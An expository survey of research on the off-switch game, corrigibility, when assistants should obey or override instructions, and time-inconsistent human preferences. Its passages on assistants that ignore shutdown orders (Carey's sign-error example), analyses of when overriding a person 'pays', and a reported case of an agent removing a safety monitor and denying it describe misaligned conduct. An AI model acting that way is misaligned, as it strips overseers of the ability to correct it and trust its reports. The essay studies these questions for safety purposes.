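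In their version, the human first sends a message consisting of past choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The assistant estimates the human's utility from these choices, then acts, does nothing or defers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the assistant will defer to a fallible human only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. They also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each. As the proof implies, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the utility never deferred. Assistants using three methods that tracked uncertainty, some of them crudely, all deferred in some cases. More usefully, rough estimates of uncertainty led to decisions close to those of the most accurate method.

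Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the comparison between deferring and receiving free information fails once the human can err, because an assistant can ignore free information but must accept the human's answer when it defers. Suppose the assistant is 99% confident that an action is good and the human errs 5% of the time. If the human says no, the chance that the action is good is still about 84%, so acting anyway has a positive expected value. An assistant free to choose after hearing the answer would lose nothing by listening, but it would act whatever the human said, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

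One could reply that the assistant is right not to defer in such cases. Neth accepts that its behaviour is rational given its beliefs, and that it looks reasonable to an outsider if those beliefs are reasonable. But the point of the off-switch game was to avoid writing down the correct reward function, and a correct prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard to write down.

### An assistant with the wrong beliefs

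The theorem assumes that the assistant's uncertainty about $U$ is well founded. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which it is not. A risky action is worth 2 to the human if a parameter $\theta$ is 0, and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The two values of $\theta$ are equally likely. A safe action is worth 1. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the assistant's reward function, which changes the −50 to +54.

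The sign error and $\theta = 1$ occur together 5% of the time. The assistant then takes the risky course and ignores an order to shut down, at a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. Since the human can never gain more than 2, no strategy gives them a positive expected value.

The faulty assistant may be quite unsure about $\theta$, but this doesn't help, because its reward function makes the risky course look good under both values. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the assistant's beliefs to be correct given what it has seen. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly limits the incentive to preserve an off switch to agents with well-founded uncertainty about their goals. An agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference has no such incentive.

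Carey's remedy is a small, separate module that shuts the assistant down on command, with code simple enough to verify. In the example, the human can then order the safe course and shut the assistant down if it does something else. The human gets 1 when the assistant works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. Carey adds that the assistant must have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and leaves open how to design such a system.

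In principle, the designer could also make the assistant uncertain about its own reward function. But Carey answers that the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will use shortcuts, which can contain errors of their own.

Adam Gleave gives a different reply in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022). He says that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. This is true, but I think it misses what is special about an off switch. People need one mainly when something else has already gone wrong, so it is a bad idea for the switch to depend on everything else working. Gleave does accept that the problem gets worse as the assistant learns. If it is already convinced that you love vanilla ice cream,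 asking for chocolate won't change that belief, and it may attribute the request to a bias.

### An assistant that knows things the human does not

In the original game, the human knows $U$, so nothing the assistant knows could improve the human's decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player only a partial view of the facts that determine $U$. It still assumes that the human is rational and that both players share the same reward.

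In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The assistant has obtained code for this, which works either on version 1.0 of the human's operating system (legacy code) or on version 2.0 (modern code). Only the human knows the version, and only the assistant knows the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
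|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The human then stops legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, because it might be modern. The pair do better, averaging 7/4, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal solution.

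A more general form of the original theorem still holds. If the assistant observes nothing relevant that the human doesn't already know, always waiting is optimal, even if neither knows all the facts. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to wait.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant should sometimes defer less when the human knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), the assistant should always let the human decide if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the full number, the average rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. The extra information lets the pair run the code in every case except the one that crashes the computer, but only if the assistant sometimes acts alone. Giving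 the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always waiting is again optimal. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one extra message makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice, and I suspect the full-communication result is more useful to designers. In the finances case, the assistant knows the terms of the account and the person knows how soon they might want a flat. If the assistant states the interest rate and the five-year lock when it asks whether to move the savings, the person can use both sets of facts instead of guessing at the terms.

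Garber and colleagues argue that there is reason to worry even if the assistant acts alone only when this is best for the human, because "best" is defined by the model's reward function, which may leave out some of what the human cares about. A designer might then reasonably accept a lower score on that function to get an assistant that defers more.

### Questions that cost time and attention

In the off-switch game, the assistant loses nothing by waiting, and the human answers at once. If questions take up the human's time and attention, the assistant should ask only when that loss is smaller than $\Delta$, much as in the paperclips game. In the earlier example with an error-free human, asking is worth 6 at 70% confidence and 0.2 at 99%. If each question causes a loss of 0.5, the assistant should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second. Benavoli and colleagues prove that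 if asking causes any loss, an assistant that already knows what a rational human wants never defers.

An answer can also come too late. Wängberg and colleagues mention share trading in milliseconds, where a human cannot process the data in time.

Freedman and Gleave relax, in turn, the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational and that feedback is free. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. If the assistant proposes the first action and is told "shut off", it learns that this action is bad. But the second might be good, and the assistant has 99 rounds left to ask about it, so the optimal assistant stays on. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the human still says "shut off", the assistant learns that nothing else is worth trying either, so it has no incentive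 to continue.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. Over many rounds, the assistant proposes whole plans, and people judge long plans less reliably than single steps. The assistant could instead ask about one step at a time, but then longer tasks require more questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. The robot would never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

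They conclude that the guarantee is fragile, because small and reasonable changes to the game break it. They also note that the failures in their examples are fairly mild. The assistant typically pauses or waits for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. This offers some reassurance about an assistant with roughly correct beliefs, whereas Carey's faulty assistant goes ahead with the rejected plan.

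### Options the person cannot rank

In the models so far, the human can always say whether the action is better than doing nothing, even if they are sometimes wrong. But people can be torn between two things they value. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, represent this with several utility functions. One option is clearly better only if it is better on all of them. Otherwise, the two are incomparable.

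The running example is an employee of an online shop who must choose whether to refund a customer, refuse, or ask for the product back first. Each outcome has a cash value and either meets the shop's returns policy or doesn't. An employee who cares about both, but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other, may be unable to rank a refund that breaks the policy against a more expensive product check that follows it.

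Problems arise when the assistant makes them choose anyway. They may give different answers to the same question on different days, and an assistant that assumes a complete ranking will treat the reversals as errors. In the 70% example, suppose the assistant has seen someone reverse similar choices about half the time and concludes that $e = 0.5$. It then values waiting at 0.5 and acting at 1, so it stops asking, which takes the decision away from the person because they find it hard.

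Benavoli and colleagues argue that people should therefore be able to answer that two options are incomparable. This bears on reinforcement learning from human feedback, where annotators usually have to pick one of two answers. With several utilities, their main result survives: a rational human's assistant never has a clearly better option than deferring, and an assistant that is certain of the utilities always has one if the human is fallible. They also expect an assistant to defer more often when it has several utilities to estimate, because it will be less sure of them, but they don't prove this. (The same paper gives shutdown instructions strict priority over the task, which is a separate proposal.)

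In a version of the model where the human can answer "I can't say" because they cannot tell two options apart, deferring has a set of possible values rather than one, and the designer must choose how the assistant uses that set. Under a strict rule, the assistant defers only if the worst value in the set is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, while under a looser rule it defers if the best value is at least that good. The looser rule leads to more deference, but nothing in the model favors either rule.

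### An assistant that does not maximise expected reward

Neth also questions the premise that the assistant maximises expected utility and is sure it will update its beliefs correctly. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or allow an agent to have no precise probabilities. People might want assistants that work this way, because many people are risk-averse themselves. Such agents sometimes prefer to avoid free information, since it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic assistant should allow some chance that it will update wrongly, which can also make free information unattractive.

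Neth's objection applies in full if the assistant hears the human's answer and then makes its own decision. But if the answer takes effect automatically and the human never errs, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of $U$, so even a risk-averse assistant has no reason to avoid it. This is probably the most robust part of the original theorem.

Neth sees a dilemma in trying to prove that an assistant will always defer. The proof needs strong assumptions that may not hold for real systems, because weaker ones that hold more widely prove little. Neth argues that the problem would remain even if failures were rare, because a single failure could be irreversible, as in Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

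The off-switch game can represent such stakes as a larger loss. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that an action is worth +10, but the remaining 1% is a loss of 2,000 rather than the earlier 20. Acting now has an expected value of −10.1, and the assistant should wait for the human's decision if the human errs less than about a third of the time. With the smaller loss, that threshold was 2%. An assistant that recognises a possible disaster therefore has a strong reason to ask, but one whose model leaves out preferences about the colour of the sky would go ahead.

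## Instructions as evidence or as commands

In the off-switch game, the human can only approve or reject what the assistant proposes. But people usually give instructions first. An assistant can treat an instruction as a command and carry it out, or treat it as evidence, work out what the person probably wants, and do whatever serves that best, which may not be what they asked for.

Neither approach looks right in every case. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples with a self-driving car. The car should give control to an owner who tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

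### What an assistant gains by disobeying

In their model, called a supervision POMDP, the human orders an action at every step. The assistant sees the situation and the order, then takes whichever action it chooses. The reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of an action, such as an account's interest rate and notice period, and $\theta$ gives the weight the human puts on each. Only the human knows $\theta$. Unlike the human in an assistance game, the human in this model follows a fixed policy and doesn't try to teach the assistant. Milli and colleagues mostly study a simplified version in which the assistant's actions don't affect later situations.

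They track two quantities at each step $n$. Obedience is the probability that the assistant's action $a_n$ matches the order $o_n$. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the human can expect compared with having the order carried out:

$$O_n = P(a_n = o_n), \qquad A_n = \mathbb{E}[R(s_n, a_n) - R(s_n, o_n)]$$

An assistant that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of exactly zero, so a positive advantage requires some disobedience.

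The ideal assistant updates its belief about $\theta$ after each order and takes the action that is best for the average $\theta$ in that belief. Milli and colleagues prove that its autonomy advantage is never negative, which follows almost immediately because obeying is always one of its options. They also prove that it obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human never errs, the latest order is the best action under every $\theta$ that the assistant still considers possible, so it has no reason to disobey.

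The third result is that if the assistant's estimate converges on the true $\theta$, its autonomy advantage approaches the maximum, and the assistant ends up obeying only optimal orders.

For example, suppose a person orders an assistant every month to put spare money into savings or toward a loan. One choice is always better by 1, but the assistant doesn't know which at first. The person has $\beta = 1$, so they order the better one 73% of the time. The assistant obeys the first order. If the second conflicts with it, the evidence is evenly balanced and the assistant loses nothing by obeying again. In the third month it can follow the majority of the three orders, which is right 82% of the time, for an autonomy advantage of 0.09. Over the years the advantage approaches 0.27 and obedience falls to 73%, the share of orders that are right.

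The assistant can eventually gain more when the person is less reliable, but it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the advantage in this example is only 0.06 in the third month but eventually approaches 0.38. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

The model leaves out some of what people dislike about disobedience. Its reward depends only on the situation and the assistant's action, so overruling someone never lowers the reward in itself. The human in the model also keeps giving orders the same way whether or not the assistant follows them. Real people might exaggerate their orders or stop using the assistant if it ignored a quarter of what they told it to do.

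### When the assistant's model is wrong

The ideal assistant needs a correct prior over $\theta$ and a correct $\beta$. Milli and colleagues also study a cruder maximum-likelihood assistant, which ignores the prior and acts on whichever $\theta$ makes the orders given so far most probable.

This version follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action, provided the designer puts a large cap on the size of the weights. Without a cap there is no single best estimate, because scaling the weights up always makes the order a little more probable. If an assistant using any other estimate of $\theta$ would follow the first order, this one does too. The ideal assistant might not, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order.

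An assistant that uses maximum likelihood also takes the same actions when its value of $\beta$ is wrong. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the probabilities of the orders as doubling $\beta$, and it doesn't change which action is best. Misjudging the person's reliability therefore affects only the scale of the weights the assistant infers. The ideal assistant can make mistakes when $\beta$ is wrong, because $\beta$ determines how much the orders count against its prior.

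Neither version works when a feature is missing. Suppose one account pays 1% with instant access, a second pays 3% with a month's notice, and a third pays 5% but locks the money up for five years. The person scores the accounts 10, 9 and 0 for access, and values a point of access as much as a percentage point of interest. The accounts are then worth 11, 12 and 5 to them, so they order the assistant to choose the second.

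If the assistant's model includes only interest, a positive weight ranks the 5% account highest and a negative weight ranks the 1% account highest, so no weight makes the middle account the best. The assistant therefore never follows this order, however often the person repeats it. If it has inferred from earlier orders that the person likes interest, it picks the five-year account, and the autonomy advantage is −7.

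Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features at each step. They drew the weights and features from a normal distribution and set the human's $\beta$ to 0.5 (they write it as 2, because they divide by $\beta$ where the formula used here multiplies). When the maximum-likelihood assistant was missing features, it obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with blind obedience. When it had irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, because extra features give the assistant more ways to explain an order as sensible. Its advantage was still positive and converged to the maximum. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

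They also give the assistant a way to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. With a complete set of features, it should nearly always have done so. If the share of orders it would have followed falls noticeably below 100%, the assistant concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this assistant did better than the plain maximum-likelihood version when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

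The test detects a missing feature only if the assistant's model can't explain some orders without it. Without the middle account, the assistant can explain an order for either remaining account by the weight the person puts on interest. If someone picks the 1% account for its instant access, the assistant concludes that they dislike interest, and the test doesn't detect the error.

### Saying what to do or what matters

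In Milli and colleagues' model, the human can only order actions, but people can also explain what they care about. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares these two kinds of language, instructions and descriptions. The paper treats an instruction such as "pick the spotted red mushroom" as a partial policy, because it specifies what to do in some situations. A description such as "blue mushrooms are bad" gives information about the reward function.

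Their task has nine kinds of mushroom, three in each patch. A speaker who knows what the mushrooms are worth sees the first patch and makes one statement. The listener then picks a mushroom there and in a number of patches that the speaker hasn't seen. If $H$ is the total number of patches, the speaker chooses the statement that maximises

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

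where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the listener's expected reward in the first patch and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over patches it might meet later. The horizon $H$ measures how long the listener will act without supervision.

In simulations, instructions outperformed descriptions when the horizon $H$ was 1, and earned the highest possible reward. Descriptions were better at longer horizons because a mushroom named in an instruction appears in only a third of patches, and a listener who takes the instruction literally picks at random in the rest. A description of the colour green is useful wherever there is a green mushroom.

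Sumers and colleagues then asked 99 people to play a foraging guide. Each advised 28 tourists, who would visit one patch the guide could see and zero, one or three the guide could not. Almost everyone used both instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions for tourists with a single patch to visit and descriptions for the others. So people seem to adjust what they say to how independently the listener will act. By the same logic, someone about to let an assistant manage their money alone for a year would help it more by explaining what the money is for than by listing transfers.

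The participants' statements also conveyed more than their literal meaning. Sumers and colleagues gave the 2,772 statements to several simulated listeners and measured the average reward each would earn in future patches. A literal listener earned 0.79. A pragmatic listener, which infers what reward function would have led the speaker to choose the statement, earned 0.93 when it knew the true horizon. One that also had to infer the horizon did slightly better, at 0.94, because people did not follow the theory exactly. Two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91.

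Inferring the speaker's horizon helps the listener judge how far to generalise. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the current patch, so it provides little evidence about other patches, whereas a description suggests that the speaker is thinking further ahead.

Many ordinary requests are a mixture of the two. If someone says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight happens to be expensive, an assistant that looks only at the choice might conclude that they like expensive flights. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, point out that the wording makes this less likely, since the person mentioned the airline and not the price. In their model, the probability that a person with preferences $\theta$ makes the statement $u$ in a given situation is

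$$P(u \mid \theta) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The first term covers statements meant to get the right flight now, and the second covers statements that describe the person's general preferences. The number $\alpha$ measures how shortsighted the speaker is.

Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 statements from pairs of people playing a booking game. One player knew the preferences, and the other had to book flights over six rounds and earned more by choosing correctly without asking again. Some players asked for "the flight that is $64", which is nearly useless in later rounds, while others tried to describe everything they cared about. The model that used both terms had a 12% relative gain in accuracy over models that treated language only as a description of actions.

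A person's actions can clarify an ambiguous instruction. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed 120 people short animations in which a human and a robot cooperate to reach one of four gems behind locked doors. Half of the participants also saw a request from the human at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?". A model that combined the request with the pair's movements closely matched participants' guesses about the goal (correlation 0.96). Participants who saw the request guessed faster and more confidently, and the movements resolved the remaining ambiguity. However, the participants were only watching, while an assistant has to act before the scene ends.

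An assistant can apply the same reasoning to a written goal. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in 2017, the assistant treats a stated reward function as evidence about the true one and stays uncertain about how the two differ. For instance, somebody who tells an assistant to "maximise interest" when choosing between two instant-access accounts has not said whether they would lock their money away for five years. Both accounts offer instant access, so the instruction works for that choice whether or not the person cares about access.

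### Mistaking ordinary speech for teaching

This inference depends on the assistant understanding why people say what they say. If somebody asks for the JetBlue flight only because it leaves at noon, an assistant that infers a preference for JetBlue will keep booking it on later trips. The opposite mistake is to treat "I care about leaving on time" as applying to only one trip, so the person has to repeat it before the next.

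Sumers and colleagues cite Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) as evidence that it is safest to assume people are not trying to teach. One argument for this is that a literal assistant is, by definition, the best partner for people who don't teach, so a pragmatic one can only do worse with them. People who do teach choose what to say with a literal listener in mind, so the literal assistant does at least as well with them as with everyone else.

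In the earlier example with the two block shapes, the pragmatic robot does better on average than the literal one only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape know the signal. Designers may not know that proportion, but they don't have to assume one in advance if the listener infers what kind of speaker it has, as in the mushroom task.

### The case for obeying

The strongest practical argument for treating orders as commands is that an assistant can be confidently wrong. In the earlier example of a person who sends money to savings or toward a loan, say eight of their first ten orders were for savings. They then lose their job and want to pay off the loan. The assistant's model, like that of Milli and colleagues, assumes that $\theta$ never changes. When the next order is for the loan, the assistant still calculates a 99.3% chance that savings is the better choice, and it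 treats the order as a mistake. The person has to order loan payments six months in a row before it complies, whereas an obedient assistant would have switched at once.

A designer can reduce this problem by giving older evidence less weight, but then has to guess how quickly people change their minds, which isn't necessary if the assistant just obeys.

An obedient assistant is also easier to predict, because the person has just told it what to do. An inferring assistant's behavior depends on everything the person has ever said to it and on a prior they have probably never seen. Obedience also makes accountability simpler. If an obedient assistant makes a bad transfer, people can check the record to see who ordered it, whereas if the assistant overruled an order, somebody has to reconstruct what it believed at the time and decide whether the belief was reasonable.

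OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a further reason for having models follow a chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. This argument has less force against an assistant that disobeys only to serve the user's own goals. But the company would still choose the assistant's prior over those goals, and in hard cases that prior determines what the assistant does.

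Blind obedience is still not a good policy, because it gives up the whole autonomy advantage and doesn't help the child who switches on manual mode. Milli and colleagues recommend aiming for assistants that decide intelligently when to obey, while making sure that present ones err on the side of obedience.

### A position between the two

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, now takes an intermediate position. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which accompanied the revision of October 29, 2026, OpenAI argues that more capable models have to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. But the Spec limits what a model may do with that understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises both extremes. According to the passage, a model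 that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs.

In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

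How much a model may infer also depends on what is at stake. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, describes rules under which the weakest defaults give way when the context makes clear that the user wants something else, while stronger ones give way only when the user explicitly asks. The model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user far more than the request naturally implies, so a general request to handle someone's finances would probably not cover locking up their savings. The model must also keep what users said separate from what it has inferred about them.

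The Spec treats orders to pause or stop as commands when they come from people with the authority to give them, because the model's judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. The assistant that ignores the loan payments has this problem.

The savings and loan example gives a rough idea of what the middle position is worth. Suppose the assistant has settled on one of the two as the better choice, and the person's order conflicts with it. The assistant could obey, follow its own estimate, or point out the conflict and then do whatever the person answers. If the answer is right 73% of the time, like any other order, the person gets the better option in the following share of months:

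| What the assistant does when an order conflicts with its estimate | Estimate is right | Estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 73% | 73% |
| Asks, then obeys the answer | 93% | 53% |
| Follows its estimate | 100% | 0% |

Asking is the best of these if the assistant's estimate has between a 50% and an 88% chance of being right. Below that range it should obey, and above it overruling the person scores best. But this assumes that people answer the question as carelessly as they gave the order. If the question makes them think hard enough to answer correctly every time, asking gives 100% in the first column and 73% in the second. Apart from the time it takes, asking is then at least as good as either alternative, however accurate the estimate is.

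Mowshowitz approves of the discussion of letter and spirit, but complains that several considerations already settle many of the Spec's new examples, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. The difficult cases here are presumably those in which the assistant and the person are both confident and asking again won't change either one's mind.

The Spec also describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, which differs somewhat from what they actually do. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests that measure how well models follow it, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models do not yet fully reflect the new version. A week before the update, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

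## Requests to be overruled later

On Sunday, someone tells the assistant that manages their money, "On Friday, do not let me spend this, whatever I say." On Friday, they ask for the money. The assistant in Milli and colleagues' model would treat the two orders as noisy evidence of one fixed goal. But when the person gave the Sunday order, they predicted the Friday one and asked the assistant to ignore it.

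### Why plans reverse

A common explanation for such reversals is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $r$ that is $d$ days away has a present value of

$$\frac{r}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ sets how steeply value falls with delay. Take $k = 1$, and suppose that spending the money on Friday is worth 10 and keeping it until Monday is worth 30. On Friday, spending wins by 10 to 7.5. On Sunday, five days earlier, keeping the money wins by 3.33 to 1.67. The ranking flips half a day before the choice, although the person has learned nothing new. Preferences that reverse like this are time-inconsistent.

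Exponential discounting, the usual kind in an MDP, can't produce this reversal, because with a factor of $\gamma$ per day the comparison is always between 10 and $30\gamma^3$, however far off Friday is. Every other form of discounting can lead to reversals, as Skalse and Abate (2025) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

A naive planner assumes that they will still want the same thing later, while a sophisticated planner predicts the reversal and plans around it. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym gives a reward of $-1$ now, exercising gives $-16$ one step later, and the benefits give $30$ one step after that. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they would rather go home. The naive planner therefore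 joins but never exercises, and the sophisticated planner doesn't join. Only someone who sticks to the original plan gets the benefits, and a person can ask an assistant to hold them to it.

The Friday request is therefore evidence that the person is sophisticated. A naive person would expect to leave the money alone anyway and would have no reason to ask.

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, measure how much this foresight helps. They use a simpler bias, in which anything in the present counts $b$ times as much as anything later. Suppose $b = 2$ and writing a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, the naive planner puts it off, because 1 unit today feels like 2, which is more than the 1.5 it would take on Friday. On Friday they put it off again, because 1.5 units now feels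 like 3, which is more than the 2.25 it would take on Saturday. The sophisticated planner realises on Thursday that waiting would mean doing 2.25 units on Saturday, and writes the report that day because the work feels like only 2.

For tasks like this, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated planner's cost is never more than $b$ times the lowest possible, while a naive planner's can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Someone who knows about their bias but underestimates it can do as badly as a naive planner. The ranking reverses when the planner collects rewards. A naive planner always gets at least $1/b$ of the best total, but a sophisticated one may get only a tiny fraction of it by taking a small reward early because they don't trust themselves to wait for a larger one. Removing even a small share of the options in advance greatly improves this worst case. So an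 assistant that blocks options may be most useful to people who already know their weaknesses.

### Inferring what an inconsistent person wants

An assistant that treats every reversal as random error can misread what people want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Someone who simply prefers donuts would have little reason to take this route, because another branch of the donut store was closer to where they started. The route fits a naive planner who prefers the cafe from a distance and the donuts from the doorway. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes would take a longer route to the cafe to avoid the store.

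Evans and colleagues' model uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the walker's tastes, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planner. If the walker is naive, for example, they must like the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

In one test, the same person chose donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe. A version without time inconsistency inferred that they preferred donuts and attributed the detour to noise. Of 50 human judges, 54% (±7 percentage points) said that the person preferred the cafe. That range includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that most people agree with the model, but the judges clearly weren't just counting visits.

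Other judges found temptation the most plausible explanation when they had already seen the walker favour the cafe. Without that background, they more often suggested that the walker was mistaken about which shops were open or preferred one donut store to the other.

Watching someone for longer may not reveal what they want. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every decision problem of limited length, different reward functions can produce the same behaviour in a person who discounts hyperbolically, yet recommend different policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential rate matches the person's own discounting over the first step. The result holds even if the assistant knows the person's discount curve and has unlimited data.

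For example, suppose a one-day delay halves the value of a reward, and an assistant learns from someone's choices that an offer is worth −1 to them today. Accepting the offer might mean they lose 1 today and gain nothing, or lose 10 today and gain 18 tomorrow, which is worth $-10 + 9 = -1$ today. The person would refuse both offers equally often. Without discounting, the first is worth −1 and the second +8. If the 18 arrives whatever the person does tomorrow, their later choices won't help the assistant distinguish the two offers either.

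An assistant that sees only Friday's spending may therefore be unable to work out what the person would want on Sunday. The Sunday request helps by showing how they rank the same options ahead of time. But even an assistant that knew the rewards completely could not tell from them which ranking to follow. Skalse and Abate point out that once preferences reverse, it becomes ambiguous what it means for one policy to be better than another.

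### Four rules for Friday

If the assistant obeys the latest order, it hands over the money. This makes the Sunday request useless, and a sophisticated person would soon stop making such requests and use a locked account instead. The advantage is that people keep control of their money, and someone whose circumstances have changed gets what they now need.

If the assistant obeys the earlier order, the person keeps the 30, as they wanted on Sunday. But always obeying the earlier order is a poor rule, because it would also let a request made at the age of 20 bind someone at 60. A designer would need to limit how long such requests last and what they can cover. With these requests, unlike a revocable handover, the person deliberately gives up the right to change their mind on the day.

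The assistant could instead act on an inferred long-run reward. If the assistant counts every day equally, it refuses to hand over the money because 30 is more than 10. But it would have the same reason to refuse on Fridays when the person had made no request. The designer also has to decide that every day counts equally, since the person's behaviour may not reveal this.

A fourth approach is to strike a bargain between the two selves, perhaps by letting the person spend half. The result depends on what happens if they fail to agree. The Friday self gains nothing from a deal if the person would otherwise spend freely, and the Sunday self gains nothing if the assistant would otherwise refuse. Nash's standard bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. It gives an even split if each side's gain is measured from its own worst outcome, but neither self has much reason to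 accept that starting point.

Bargaining is more promising when the same choice comes up every week. On Friday, keeping today's money loses the person 2.5 by their current ranking. But they still want to keep the money on later Fridays, which the same ranking values at 1.48 next week, 1.0 the week after and 0.75 the week after that. These gains total 3.2, so even on Friday they would prefer a rule that covers today and the next three Fridays to no rule. They would like a rule that starts next week even better, so the agreement works only if the assistant refuses to treat today as an exception.

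### When the later self has learned something

Suppose the person's boiler breaks on Friday morning, and repairing it that day is worth 40. If they had known this on Sunday, they would have preferred to spend the money, by 6.67 to 3.33. Obeying Sunday's order now therefore goes against what the person would have wanted when they gave it.

The assistant may not be able to check whether the boiler is broken, and someone who just wants to go shopping has a reason to claim that it is. If the assistant must either always refuse or always pay, the right choice depends on the chance of a real emergency. By Sunday's ranking, always paying is better if that chance is above one in three. If every day counts equally, it is better only if the chance is above two in three. Between those values, an assistant serving the earlier self would pay and one serving a long-run reward would refuse, even though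 both refuse in the original case.

A reversal by itself is weak evidence of temptation. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) study experiments in which people choose in advance and then choose again after receiving more information. When people have a single favourite option and like others less the further they are from it, such data rule out time consistency only if the ranking of some pair of options always reverses between the two choices. So a person who asks for the money on some Fridays and not others may just be responding to events.

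Hyperbolic discounting may not be the right model of these reversals. In an experiment that followed people's plans over several dates, Casari and Dragone (2015) found widespread reversals and a demand for flexibility that neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain. People may also be unsure on Sunday what they will want on Friday. In a plan for an experiment on this uncertainty, Coutts and Toussaert (2025) criticise earlier studies for requiring definite predictions and then concluding that people who predicted wrongly were naive.

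### Removing options and limiting them

Economists have asked what kind of restriction a person should want in advance. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) model people who choose a menu in the morning and an item from it at lunchtime. Someone who wants a vegetarian meal but expects to crave a hamburger may prefer a menu without hamburgers, even if they would resist. The value of a menu $A$ is

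$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

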